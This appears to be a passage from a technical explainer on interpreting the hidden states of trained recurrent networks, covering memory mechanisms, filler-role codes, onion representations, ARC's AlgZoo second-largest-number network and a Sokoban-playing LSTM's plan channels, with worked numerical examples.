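No direction holds item A for long, so a probe trained to find A at one step would fail at the next. But slot 8 always holds the item the network is producing now, and slot 1 always holds the one it will produce next. Each slot's role stays the same while the items move, as in the shift register but not in the 30-degree rotation.

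Karuvally and colleagues knew what structure to look for. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) built MIPS, a program that tries to undo an unknown change of basis automatically and turn the network into Python code. Their networks apply no elementwise function to the hidden state, so its axes are arbitrary. If the state's update is linear apart from a constant, MIPS first rescales the state to vary equally in all directions, then uses Jordan normal form, which makes V as close to diagonal as a change of basis allows. It simplifies the remaining weights and rounds those within 0.01 of a whole number. It also looks for regular spacing between hidden states. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 all equal 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so MIPS can replace them with 1, 2, 4 and 5. It then searches for short formulas that reproduce the updates and outputs. MIPS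 produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 small tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, failed to solve.

### What makes a memory stay still or move

Neuroscientists also distinguish memories that persist in one pattern of activity from memories that pass through a sequence of patterns. Orhan and Ma (2019), in *A Diverse Range of Factors Affect the Nature of Neural Representations Underlying Short-Term Memory*, trained recurrent networks on several memory tasks to find out when each kind arises. As their title suggests, no single factor decides this. Ghazizadeh and Ching, in *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, trained thousands of networks on a working-memory task and found that they solved it with four distinct mechanisms. Pals, Macke and Barak (2023), in *Phase remembers*, describe trained networks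 whose state cycles in step with an external rhythm. These networks store the memory in the timing of the cycle relative to that rhythm.

Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, worked out why one kind of memory might be better than the other. They studied a linear network that receives one number and has to output it after a delay. Its output at other times doesn't matter. They looked for the solution that minimizes a penalty on both large weights and large activity.

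An invented example with a three-step delay shows the trade-off. A still memory can keep the number 1 on a single direction with one recurrent weight of 1, and its squared activity over the four states adds up to 4. A moving memory can enter at 0.001 on the first of four directions and grow tenfold with each move to the next, reaching 1 when the output is due. Its squared activity adds up to only about 1.01, but it needs three weights of 10, whose squares add up to 300, compared with 1 for the still memory.

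The moving memory is also more sensitive to noise. If noise adds 0.001 to the first direction at the start, the moving memory's output doubles, while the still memory's output changes by 0.1%. Qian and Pehlevan prove that total activity multiplied by sensitivity to noise is at least the square of the delay, so a linear network can't make both arbitrarily small.

They found that ordinary training from small starting weights leads to a static memory along one direction, close to the solution with the smallest weights. They saw a similar division in tanh networks trained to remember which of two signals had arrived. Under a strong penalty on weights, the networks stored the signals at separate fixed points. When the penalty on activity was large enough, those fixed points disappeared, and the state followed a path along which activity became strong only when the answer was due.

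This result concerns a single remembered value, and the authors caution that sequences may behave differently. A nearly linear network with fixed output weights can't repeat a list if its hidden state stays constant, because it would output the same thing at every step. Each item in turn has to reach the directions that affect the output.

Waves can also spread information among units. The Kempner Institute's *Traveling Waves Integrate Spatial Information Through Time* describes recurrent networks for images in which waves travel across a grid of units. The sequence of each unit's values eventually contains information about the whole image, and a researcher who examined the unit at only one step would miss it.

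### Items combined with their positions

If a network represented a list by adding up one vector for each letter, CA and AC would have the same representation. Smolensky proposed the *tensor product representation* to solve this problem. It pairs each item, or *filler*, with a *role* such as "first", multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, and adds up the results for all the pairs.

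Suppose the letter C is (1, 2), the letter A is (3, 0), the role "first" is (1, 1) and the role "second" is (1, −1). In CA, the first letter contributes (1, 2, 1, 2) and the second contributes (3, 0, −3, 0). Their sum, (4, 2, −2, 2), is the code for CA, while the code for AC is (4, 2, 2, −2). In general, each of the four numbers in a pair's code depends on both letters. But adding the first half of the code for CA to the second half gives (2, 4), twice the vector for C, and subtracting the second half from the first gives (6, 0), twice the vector for A. The same two calculations recover the first and second letters of any pair.

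McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks develop such codes without being designed to. One test used pairs of GRUs that reverse lists of one to six letters. The first GRU, the encoder, reads the list. The second, the decoder, starts from the encoder's final hidden state and writes the list backwards. The researchers trained ten pairs, and all ten reversed every unseen test list correctly.

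They then fitted an equation to the encoder's final states:

```
E ≈ M (f_1 ⊗ r_1 + f_2 ⊗ r_2 + ...) + b
```

Here ⊗ is the filler-role product, and M and b stretch, rotate and shift the sum to match the hidden state. The fit also chooses the vectors for the letters and roles, but the researchers decide which roles exist. After fitting, they gave the decoder the equation's result in place of the encoder's state and counted how often it still reversed the whole list correctly.

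When each role specified a letter's distance from both ends of the list, the decoder succeeded on at least 99.98% of test lists in all ten pairs. It did almost as well when roles specified only the distance from the right end, but poorly when they specified only the distance from the left. This makes sense for reversal, which begins with the last letter. The decoder also did poorly when every letter had the same role, because that discards the order.

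The roles that counted from both ends again succeeded more than 99% of the time on average for GRUs that copied lists or interleaved letters from the two ends. A code without positions worked well when McCoy and colleagues trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, because the original order doesn't matter for that task.

The equation predicts that, for lists of equal length, the code for QMZ minus the code for QST plus the code for VST equals the code for VMZ. Replacing Q with V in the first position changes the hidden state in the same way whatever the other letters are. That change can involve every unit, because M spreads each product over the whole state.

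The study's more targeted edits, such as moving "clever" so that it describes the lawyer instead of the doctor, concern large language models, which are transformers. Its evidence about recurrent networks comes from replacing the whole encoding. The study describes the structure of a GRU's final state but doesn't explain how the network builds that code while it reads. The network doesn't have to calculate any products to reach that state.

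### Positions stored at different scales

The filler-role equation is linear in its products, and travelling waves use linear slots. Some researchers make the stronger claim that networks encode every concept as a direction. Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a counterexample in small GRUs (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024).

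A single unit could store the digits 3, 7 and 2 as the number 3.72. Each digit has its own scale, so we can recover the 7 by dropping the 3, multiplying by 10 and taking the whole part. No weighted readout can do this, because it would have to return 7 for both 3.72 and 8.72 but 9 for 3.92. We can still easily change the 7 to a 5 by adding (5 − 7) × 0.1, which gives 3.52.

Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs with 48 to 1,024 units to repeat lists of up to nine symbols drawn from a set of 30. They first tested whether each position had its own group of directions by running the network on two lists and swapping parts of the two final states. For example, if the parts for positions 1 and 3 in the state for KDMC are replaced with those from BRAT, the network should produce BDAC.

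Because these groups might not line up with units, they trained a rotation of the axes and assigned each rotated axis to at most one position, leaving the GRU's own weights unchanged. When this failed for the smaller networks, they tried assigning axes to pairs of neighbouring symbols. Such pairs would help a network that has just produced one symbol to look up the next.

In the smallest networks, the GRU's gates closed gradually as the list went on, letting in each new symbol at a smaller scale. This suggested another answer to Csordás and colleagues, who learned a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position. To replace one symbol with another, they added the difference between the two vectors, multiplied by the scale for that position. They call these layered codes "onion representations". The table gives the percentage of lists that each method changed correctly, along with the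 GRU's original accuracy.

| Number of units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the list correctly | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Separate directions for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Separate directions for neighbouring pairs | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Different scales for each position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The smallest networks responded only to changes in scale. This agrees with Karuvally and colleagues, who remarked that their networks could switch to nonlinear codes when they had few units for the task. Changing the scale also worked on the large networks, so success with this method doesn't rule out separate directions.

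In the GRU with 1,024 units, the gates shut sharply, and different units froze at different positions in the list. Csordás and colleagues describe the resulting groups as lined up with the unit axes. A single unit therefore stored part of the symbol at one position, but it took a group of units to identify the symbol. This GRU differed from the other networks because of its size, since they all had the same kind of gates and did the same task.

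### An orbit and six neurons

Descriptions of the whole state and of single units can both be correct. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a network that needs both. A *hidden Markov model* is a random process that moves among hidden states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on its current state. The simplest one in the paper has two states and a 5% chance of switching at each step. One state emits the first of three symbols 99% of the time, and the other emits the third just as often.

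They trained ReLU networks to produce sequences with the same statistics. The network they analysed most closely had 150 units and received 100 random numbers at every step, which were its only source of randomness. Without input, it had a single fixed point rather than one for each hidden state. The random input kept pushing the state away from this point and around a closed orbit. The orbit had two slow regions, one for each common symbol, with fast crossings between them. Linearising around the fixed point could not account for this behaviour.

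Torre and colleagues then looked for units that started the crossings and found two groups of three, which they call *kick neurons*. One group acts when the state leaves the first slow region and the other when it leaves the second. A kick neuron's input to ReLU is strongly negative in a slow region, approaches zero near the region's edge, and is positive during the crossing.

If a kick neuron's total input is −2, noise of 0.3 raises it to −1.7, and ReLU still gives 0. If the total is −0.1, the same noise raises it to 0.2 and the neuron switches on. It then excites the other two kick neurons in its group and inhibits the opposing three. Two larger groups, comprising about 70 units, accumulate the random input and determine when the kick neurons' total inputs get close to zero.

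Silencing the kick neurons, or cutting off the noise that reached them through the larger groups, trapped the state in its slow region. Doubling the kick neurons' activity made the state overshoot the opposite region. As a control, manipulating units outside the larger groups did not stop the network from switching.

A kick neuron therefore means that a particular switch is starting, and the network depends on the neuron's group to make that switch. Explaining what is switching requires the orbit as well as the six neurons. The unit axes also matter to the mechanism, because ReLU applies a threshold to each unit and not to other directions. For hidden Markov models with more connections between states, the networks combined several orbits of the same kind.

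### Structure that the network doesn't use

Reading a group of units gives the researcher much more freedom than reading one. A flexible readout can find structure that the network doesn't use, or even calculate a property that the network never calculates. Suppose a network works as a shift register and holds the inputs 2, 7 and 5. A readout that picks the largest entry returns 7, and it will find the maximum of every new list too, even though the network only copies its inputs and never compares them.

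A linear readout can also fit its labels by accident. If there are no more labelled states than units, and the states are linearly independent, some weighted combination of units will match any set of labels, even random ones. Testing the readout on new data reveals an accidental fit, but doesn't show whether the network uses the labelled property.

The same question arises when a simpler model imitates the network. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, group similar hidden states into clusters and learn the probabilities of moving between them. On real text, the resulting model agreed with the network over 90% of the time on average, compared with less than 60% for an earlier method. This agreement makes the model a useful summary of the network's behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the network treats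 all states in a cluster alike, because two different procedures can give the same answers.

A causal test checks whether the network itself can use the proposed code. McCoy and colleagues replaced the encoder's state with the output of their equation and left the decoder unchanged, so the equation had to supply information in a form the decoder already used. They also point out that their equation can't fit every code. Identifying each letter by its two neighbours allows 729 roles, while counting from both ends needs only 21, yet the 21 roles worked better. Counting only from the left gives the equation as many adjustable numbers as counting only from the right, but the two often produced very different results.

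Their test is better evidence for filler-role products than for any particular set of roles. If a GRU counted only from the left, an equation that included counts from both ends would still fit it perfectly, because the count from the right could be given zero weight.

Csordás and colleagues also used the unchanged network to judge their edits, but they trained the rotation to make those edits succeed. The method had far more freedom in the large networks, because a rotation of 1,024 axes has 523,776 adjustable angles, while a rotation of 48 has 1,128. Two other findings make this extra freedom a less likely explanation for the difference. The rotation succeeded on a small control network that didn't receive its own outputs as inputs, and the gates of the largest GRU closed at separate positions without any rotation.

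The evidence for the sentiment line and the travelling waves comes mainly from the networks' own update rules, so the structure is less likely to be an artifact of a readout. Editing the hidden state would test the explanations more directly. Researchers could move the state along the sentiment line halfway through a review and check whether the output changes by the predicted amount, or swap the contents of two slots and check whether the network repeats the list in the new order.

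Such edits also guard against choosing directions the way principal component analysis does, just because the state varies most along them. In the invented moving memory, the state's value along the first direction never exceeds 0.001, so its variation is a millionth of that along the last direction. Yet at the start, adding 0.001 along the first direction doubles the answer, while adding the same amount along the last has no effect. Qian and Pehlevan saw this mismatch between variation and effect in networks trained to match a signal from the motor cortex of mice choosing between left and right. As they penalized activity more heavily relative to weights, pushing the state along directions outside the main task signals became more likely to reverse the network's choice.

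## Two recurrent networks examined unit by unit

The studies so far either picked out a few remarkable units or treated the hidden state as a whole. Two groups of researchers have instead each tried to explain every part of a trained network's hidden state. One network has 16 units and finds the second-largest number in a list, and the other has thousands of units and plays a puzzle game.

### A running maximum in two units

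In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks meant as test cases for researchers who hope to understand neural networks completely. One of them takes ten random numbers, one at a time, and then gives the position of the second-largest. It is a simple recurrent network with ReLU and no bias terms. It has 432 parameters (16 input weights, 256 recurrent weights and 160 output weights) and is right 95.3% of the time.

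ARC first rescaled the units, which ReLU permits without any change in behaviour. The weights into units 2 and 4 then turned out to be close to 0, 1 or −1. If x is the newest number, the rounded weights give

```
unit 2 = ReLU(old unit 2 + old unit 4)
unit 4 = ReLU(x − old unit 2 − old unit 4)
```

No other unit has a strong connection to either of these.

Let s be the sum of the two old values. Both came out of ReLU, so s can't be negative, and unit 2 becomes s. Unit 4 becomes ReLU(x − s), which equals max(x, s) − s, because both expressions are x − s when x is larger and 0 when it isn't. The new values of the two units therefore add up to max(x, s).

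So at every step, the sum of the two units is replaced by the newest number if that number is larger, and otherwise stays as it was. Since the sum starts at 0, it is always the largest number so far, or 0 if every number has been negative. Unit 2 is the value this maximum had one step earlier, and unit 4 is the amount by which the newest number raised it. Here are the two units on a short list:

| Newest number | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
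|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The memory depends entirely on ReLU. Without it, the new sum would be s + x − s, or x, so unit 2 would hold the previous number and unit 4 the change since then. With ReLU, unit 2 holds the previous maximum and unit 4 holds any increase over it. Balduzzi and Ghifary left σ out of their argument, which gives the wrong answer for this pair. The two-by-two block of V that connects the units squares to zero, so under their unfolded sum every number would disappear from both units two steps after it arrived. In the real pair, the 5 stays for as long as it is the maximum.

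### Maxima that leave one number out

Three more units build on this pair. With rounded weights, their updates are

```
unit 6 = ReLU(old unit 2 − x)
unit 7 = ReLU(old unit 2 + old unit 4 − x)
unit 1 = ReLU(old unit 2 + old unit 4 + old unit 6 − old unit 7 − x)
```

The same identity applies to each. Unit 7 is the largest number so far, including the newest, minus the newest, so it is zero whenever the newest number is the largest. Unit 6 is similar, but it uses old unit 2, which is one step behind, so the maximum in unit 6 leaves out the number just before the newest. Unit 1 subtracts old unit 7 from old unit 6, which gives the difference between a maximum that leaves a number out and one that includes it. Adding this difference to the running maximum gives a maximum that leaves out the number two places before the newest.

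After the network reads 3, 5, −1 and 2, unit 7 is 3, unit 6 is 3 and unit 1 is 1. Adding back the newest number, 2, gives 5, 5 and 3, which are the maximum of the whole list, the maximum without the −1 and the maximum without the 5. Removing the 5 lowers the maximum to 3, so 5 is the largest number and 3 is the second-largest. ARC extended the idea by hand to a network with 22 units, which forms all ten of these leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time.

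All five units depend on the old values of other units. Like the units of the shift register, units 6, 7 and 1 keep almost nothing of their own old values, yet we can derive a formula for each from the weights that holds for any list of numbers. The formulas are exact for the rounded weights and approximate for the trained ones. ARC did not work out how much the approximation matters, but notes that the error is larger for the more complicated units.

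### The other eleven units

Most of the remaining 11 units have many strong connections, so nobody can split them into small groups and solve one group at a time. ARC could not match most of the trained network's units with units in the handmade network. An exact match was impossible because the handmade network has six more units.

One of the readers who took up the problem, commenting on *AlgZoo*, studied what units 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the previous hidden state and approximated it as a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest number arrived. This accounted for 99.2% of the variation, though nearer 95% in some subsets of the data. ARC's formulas have the same form, because a maximum that leaves out one number equals the largest number, or the second-largest if the largest was left out. The fit therefore supports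 the formulas for units 1, 6 and 7 and suggests that unit 8 does something related. The reader had not worked out how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's *position*, which it has to output.

Another reader, Martin Keane, found a possible answer in the hidden state as a whole. The state follows a spiral as the network reads, and the output weights convert the angle it has reached into a position in the list. This resembles the rotating codes of the previous section, where an input's direction depends on its age. The spiral is nearly the same whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest, but the network has to distinguish these two cases. According to Keane, a shift of the state about a quarter of the spiral's size separates them.

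Keane also reports that almost every ablation hurt accuracy dramatically, so the network appears to use all its units. But this is weak evidence about what each unit represents. In the rounded equations, fixing unit 4 at zero keeps unit 2 at zero, and unit 7 then responds only to the newest number. Removing unit 4 would do great damage whatever it stood for, because so many other units depend on it. A better test would be to add 2 to unit 4 in the middle of a list and check whether the network then behaves as if the running maximum were 2 higher.

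### ARC's standard for an explanation

ARC asks for an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from the weights, and does not regard a description of some of the units as an explanation. The estimate should be at least as close as one from running the network on random lists with the same amount of computation. Sampling 10,000 lists gives a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points for this network. For full understanding, the explanation's total surprise, measured in bits, should also be no greater than the amount of optimisation that went into choosing the weights. Surprise includes whatever the explanation has to check in the weights instead of deriving, and any part of the accuracy it leaves unaccounted for.

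The smallest network in the same family probably meets that standard. It has two units and reads two numbers, so its task is to find the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a handmade version that is always right. In that version, unit 1 ends up as ReLU(second − first) and unit 2 as ReLU(first − second). The trained version makes about one mistake in 13,000 lists. ARC deduced this error rate from the weights and put the total surprise at around 40 bits, which it considers plausible for the amount of optimisation involved. The method checks every linear piece of the network's function separately, and a network with 16 units and ten steps has too many pieces to check this way.

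By this standard, the five formulas are a start. When Keane described the spiral, Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that correlations would have to be deduced from the weights, not just observed. About six months after the post appeared, Hilton knew of no specific work on these networks outside the comments and called the progress in the comments "fairly marginal". ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* has since reported estimates that beat sampling, but for wide feedforward networks with random weights. ARC is still working on extending this to trained networks.

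I think the standard is too demanding for deciding whether a unit means something. Unit 7 tracks the gap between the newest number and the maximum, whether or not anyone can predict the 95.3%. The standard does show, though, how little the five formulas cover. They explain how the network could obtain the value of the second-largest number, but not its position, which depends on units that nobody has explained.

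### A network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a grid of floors and walls. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error. Earlier researchers had used probes to read the network's planned moves from its hidden state, but Taufeeque and colleagues found they could read the plan directly from the units.

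The network has three LSTM layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer's hidden state consists of 32 grids the size of the board, called *channels*, with one unit per square. The three layers have 96 channels in total, and each channel has 100 units on the 10-by-10 boards used in training. The network uses *convolutions* instead of full matrices. Each unit's gates receive input only from its own square, the eight squares around it, and a summary of the whole board, and the weights are the same at every square.

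Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and sorted them as follows:

| Group | Channels | What an active square marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will be pushed from here in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The player will leave here in one particular direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Next action, local | 4 | The player's next move, shown on the player's square |
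| Next action, pooled | 4 | The player's next move, shown on every square |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the player |
| No label | 21 | No pattern that the researchers could recognise |

They call the first three groups *path channels*. In a box-right channel, for instance, a strong value on a square means a box on that square will be pushed right. Some channels use negative values for this. Many are also offset from the board by a square or two, and the researchers corrected for the offset.

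The network has short-term channels for moves up to about ten steps ahead and long-term channels for moves about ten to fifty steps ahead. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first one is over, and then the short-term channel for the second push becomes active.

### How the weights extend a plan

Plans grow from both ends. The weights from the image start short pieces of path next to boxes and targets, and the recurrent weights lengthen them, usually one square at a time. This simplified row of squares, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6, shows the box-right channel:

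```
square         1  2  3  4  5  6
start          1  0  0  0  1  0
next update    1  1  0  1  1  0
next update    1  1  1  1  1  0
```

One set of weights passes activity to the right, away from the box, and another passes it to the left, back from the target. Negative contributions from the image and the entity channels stop the path from extending beyond either end. Weaker weights connect channels for different directions, which lets a path turn a corner when it can't continue straight.

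Walls produce negative values, and the same recurrent weights carry these back along a path that runs into a wall, so the path fades and another can take its place. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by making the negative values positive when a neighbouring piece of plan was about to collapse. The neighbouring piece survived in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but in only 48.9% for short-term ones. They note that negative values in short-term channels also have other uses, such as settling conflicts between two directions on the same square, where each channel suppresses the other until only the stronger one stays active. When they removed the weights between the box-down and box-right channels on a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

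Every connection that moves a plan from one square to the next is an off-diagonal entry of the network's recurrent weights. These connections mix the units as the shift register does, moving activity from one unit to another while the unit for "push right from square 3" keeps its meaning.

The Sokoban network also depends on mixing to remember, whereas Lakretz and colleagues' number units relied on the memory cell. Replacing the Sokoban network's memory cells with their average values at the start of each move lowered the share of levels solved by only 21%. Doing the same to the output vector h, which reaches the next step through the convolutions, left the network unable to solve any level.

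### Editing the plan

To find out where the plan is stored, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the previous values of a group of channels and let the network recompute them from the current board and the other channels. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels, to match the size of the other group, still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

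They also edited channels to make the player take a different move. The edits worked 99.7% of the time on the pooled next-action channels and 86.3% on the box-movement channels, but only 53.2% on the agent-movement channels. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the agent-movement channels having no effect while the player is pushing a box.

The same experiment with directions found by probes succeeded 82.5% of the time for box moves and 20.7% for the player's moves. The difference from the results with individual channels is within the margin of error for boxes but large for the player. Taufeeque and colleagues believe the player's result differs because the probes gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. In this experiment, reading individual channels worked at least as well as fitting a direction across many.

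Two further experiments tested the account of the weights. In one, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network took the longer route, because that route reached the target with stronger activity. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter had two, the network took the shorter. This suggests the network normally prefers short routes only because they connect to the target sooner. In the other experiment, the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2, and the network solved a 40-by-40 level on which its plans had previously faded out. When they multiplied the weights by 1.4, activity on this level became chaotic.

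### What stayed unexplained

The 21 unlabeled channels make up over a fifth of the total. Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as not very useful, which is consistent with the small effect of erasing the 37 non-path channels, which include these 21. But the experiment erased only what those channels had carried over from earlier steps, so they may still contribute to the calculation within a step.

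The researchers can't yet explain how the network switches between boxes when it interleaves pushes of different boxes to save walking. They also can't explain why small, apparently irrelevant changes to a level, such as moving the player by one square, sometimes change which plan the network chooses.

The neat pattern of weights is also an average, which would hide anything else these weights do. Many of the individual sets of weights connecting box-down channels show the expected pattern, but most don't match it exactly. According to the paper, most of the others are shifted or have an extra square or two.

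### The two networks on the four tests

The descriptions of AlgZoo's five units come from the weights, so nobody had to try labels until one matched. The Sokoban labels came from inspection, so Taufeeque and colleagues checked them by predicting each channel from 17 features of the board and the future moves. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the box-movement channels, but only 0.21 when the future moves were left out. For unlabelled channels, the average correlation with all 17 features was 0.40, so the boundary between labelled and unlabelled channels is gradual. Mixed selectivity is also common. For example, one channel marks both squares from which boxes will go down and squares from which the player will go up, left or right.

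AlgZoo's formulas hold for every list and every time step, apart from the approximation error. The Sokoban labels still applied on boards far larger than those used in training, although the plans themselves faded. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks separately and used an automatic method to look for the same structure. They found 28 to 36 channels for planned moves in each network, along with similar weights for extending plans.

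The evidence from interventions is clearly stronger for the Sokoban network. Edits to that network changed the player's move as expected from the labels, whereas the AlgZoo ablations reduced performance without showing what any particular unit represented.

Neither group reports a rotation control. For AlgZoo's first pair of units, the result would depend on which quantity the axes were tested against. The running maximum is the sum of units 2 and 4, so the axis halfway between them tracks it perfectly and neither unit does. Unit 2 perfectly tracks the maximum before the newest number, and every other axis in the plane tracks it less well. A better reason to think the unit axes matter is that unit 4 subtracts the old maximum from the newest number and its ReLU cuts off the result at zero, which works only because the difference arrives at one unit. The weights also suggest that the unit axes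 matter. Unit 2 has two recurrent inputs with weights close to 1 and fourteen with weights close to 0, and a random rotation of the 16 axes would almost certainly spread the two large weights across many inputs.

In Sokoban, the comparison with probes is the closest thing to a control. It shows that the channels do better than two particular sets of fitted directions, but not that they do better than random axes.

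### Does the grid do the work?

Convolution makes the Sokoban network easier to study. Since all 100 units of a channel share their weights, 96 descriptions cover 9,600 units, and a researcher can view a channel as a picture. Convolution also ties each unit to a place on the board, because the unit receives most of its input from nearby squares. This tie isn't absolute, since in one channel the unit at a single square near the edge of the board seems to track how far the game has progressed.

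But convolution can't explain why a channel stands for one direction of movement. If we replaced box-right and box-down with their sum and difference at every square, changing the convolution weights could compensate, because the same weights apply at every square. Only tanh and the gates could make the two versions behave differently. The network's image encoder, for example, uses convolutions on the same grid but has no nonlinearity, and Taufeeque and colleagues treat its channels as arbitrary. To interpret its weights, they first had to multiply them by the weights of the next layer.

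The layout probably helps in a less direct way. Each Sokoban square has its own units, so the network can record where something will happen by which unit is active. In AlgZoo, all the numbers enter through the same 16 weights, so the network can distinguish positions only by when the numbers arrived. A hidden state that rotates over time is a natural way to record arrival times, and it spreads the record over many units.

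Network size may also matter, as it did for Csordás and colleagues' GRUs. AlgZoo's network has 16 units for a task on which ARC's handmade solution uses 22, so it may have too few units to give each feature its own. Training the same network with more units would test this. For Sokoban, the corresponding experiment would be to train an LSTM without convolutions, but Taufeeque and colleagues warn that such a network might learn a different algorithm.

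## What makes training line up features with units

The AlgZoo and Sokoban networks differ in task, size, layout and nonlinearity, so comparing them can't show which of these gave the Sokoban network its readable units. Other researchers have changed one thing at a time, such as the activation function σ, the penalty on activity or the training data. Much of their evidence suggests that training lines up features with units when the units can't be negative.

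### Units that can't go below zero

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained recurrent networks on one task, two tasks or a set of 15. In some tasks the network had to point in the direction of a stimulus, and in others in the opposite direction, either at once or after a delay. The networks reused *dynamical motifs*, such as a ring of fixed points that stores a direction until it is time to respond.

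In the networks trained on all 15 tasks, when units could not be negative, many units varied strongly with the stimulus in a few task phases and hardly at all in the rest. These units fell into groups that served particular motifs. Silencing one group reduced performance only on tasks with a delayed response. Tanh networks, whose units can be negative, had similar motifs, but the motifs did not line up with the units.

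Motifs that might interfere with each other need perpendicular directions, and tanh units can easily provide these without being split between motifs. The patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, yet both use both units. If values can't be negative, no term in the sum can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every unit is zero in at least one of the two patterns. Perpendicular patterns then have to use different units. Training also penalized activity, which discouraged units from staying at high values when they weren't in use.

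This explains why a motif gets its own *group* of units, but it doesn't give each unit in the group a separate meaning. A ring of fixed points also needs at least two units.

In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, Tolmachev and Engel (2025) compared ReLU, logistic and tanh networks with 100 units each. In one task, the network received evidence about motion and colour, and a cue for which to judge. To find out how each network ignored the irrelevant evidence, they fitted a small network to its activity.

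ReLU and logistic networks inhibited the units that received the irrelevant evidence. If the cue contributes −2 to such a ReLU unit, irrelevant evidence of 1 has no effect because the total stays below zero, but evidence of 3 raises the unit's activity to 1. Tanh networks instead pushed these units to the flat top of the tanh curve. If the cue contributes 3, the unit's activity is 0.995, and evidence of 2 raises it by only 0.005. The cue pushes the relevant units to the flat bottom of the curve. If it contributes −3 there, the same evidence raises their activity by 0.23. When Tolmachev and Engel supplied stronger irrelevant evidence than they had used in training, it influenced the ReLU and logistic networks but not the tanh ones, as expected from these mechanisms.

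The responses of single units also differed between activation functions. When units were plotted by their responses, ReLU and logistic units spread out along the arms of a cross, while most tanh units sat in one central cluster with a few far away. Part of this difference was present before training, and training amplified it. Non-negativity can't be the only thing that matters, though, because on two other tasks logistic networks were often as different from ReLU networks as from tanh networks.

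For some tasks, tanh is a better choice than ReLU for getting meaningful units. Tolmachev and Engel point out that three tanh units can store the states of three independent switches, one per unit. Without other input, a tanh unit with a weight of 2 to itself settles at 0.96 or −0.96, whichever is closer, and it stays there until a strong input flips it. A single ReLU unit can't hold two stable values this way, so a ReLU network has to spread each switch over several units.

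The LSTM units for sentiment and grammatical number can take negative as well as positive values, so something else must have aligned these features with single units. The gates are a plausible cause, as Radford and colleagues suggested. Suppose an LSTM stored grammatical number along the direction (1, 1) of two cell entries and an open quotation along (1, −1). To keep the number, both forget gates would have to stay at 1, which would also keep the quotation. To clear the quotation, the network would then have to write a new value that exactly cancelled the old one. If each feature had its own entry, the network could clear the quotation by closing one forget gate.

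### Moving the privileged axes

An activation function can apply its nonlinearity along directions other than the unit axes, and any alignment it causes should then follow those directions. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests this with activation functions built around other directions. After training, the networks' activity clustered only around those directions. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) compares ordinary activation functions with counterparts that have different symmetries, to separate the function's influence from that of the optimiser, the initial weights and other parts of training.

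The first result is good evidence that the function's axes determine where activity clusters, since moving the axes moved the clusters. However, activity can cluster around an axis even if that axis doesn't correspond to anything we can describe. To predict which features end up on which units, we also need to know something about the features.

### Two variables and two units

*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) examines when a network represents each feature in its own units. Its networks are trained under two constraints taken from biology. ReLU keeps activity nonnegative, like neurons' firing rates, and penalties on squared activity and squared weights model the energy neurons use to fire and maintain connections.

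Two units and two variables are enough to show how the constraints work. Let s₁ and s₂ be variables that average zero and range from −1 to 1, and compare these two ways of storing them:

```
separate:   z_1 = s_1 + 1                  z_2 = s_2 + 1
mixed:      z_1 = 0.71 s_1 + 0.71 s_2 + b  z_2 = 0.71 s_1 − 0.71 s_2 + b
```

The mixed version is the separate one rotated by 45 degrees and reflected, with new constants. Both versions retain all the information. They have the same total squared input weights, the same total squared output weights, and the same total variance across their units. A unit's average squared activity is its variance plus the square of its average value, which here is its constant. The version with the smaller sum of squared constants therefore has the lower penalty. Each constant has to be just large enough to keep its unit from going negative.

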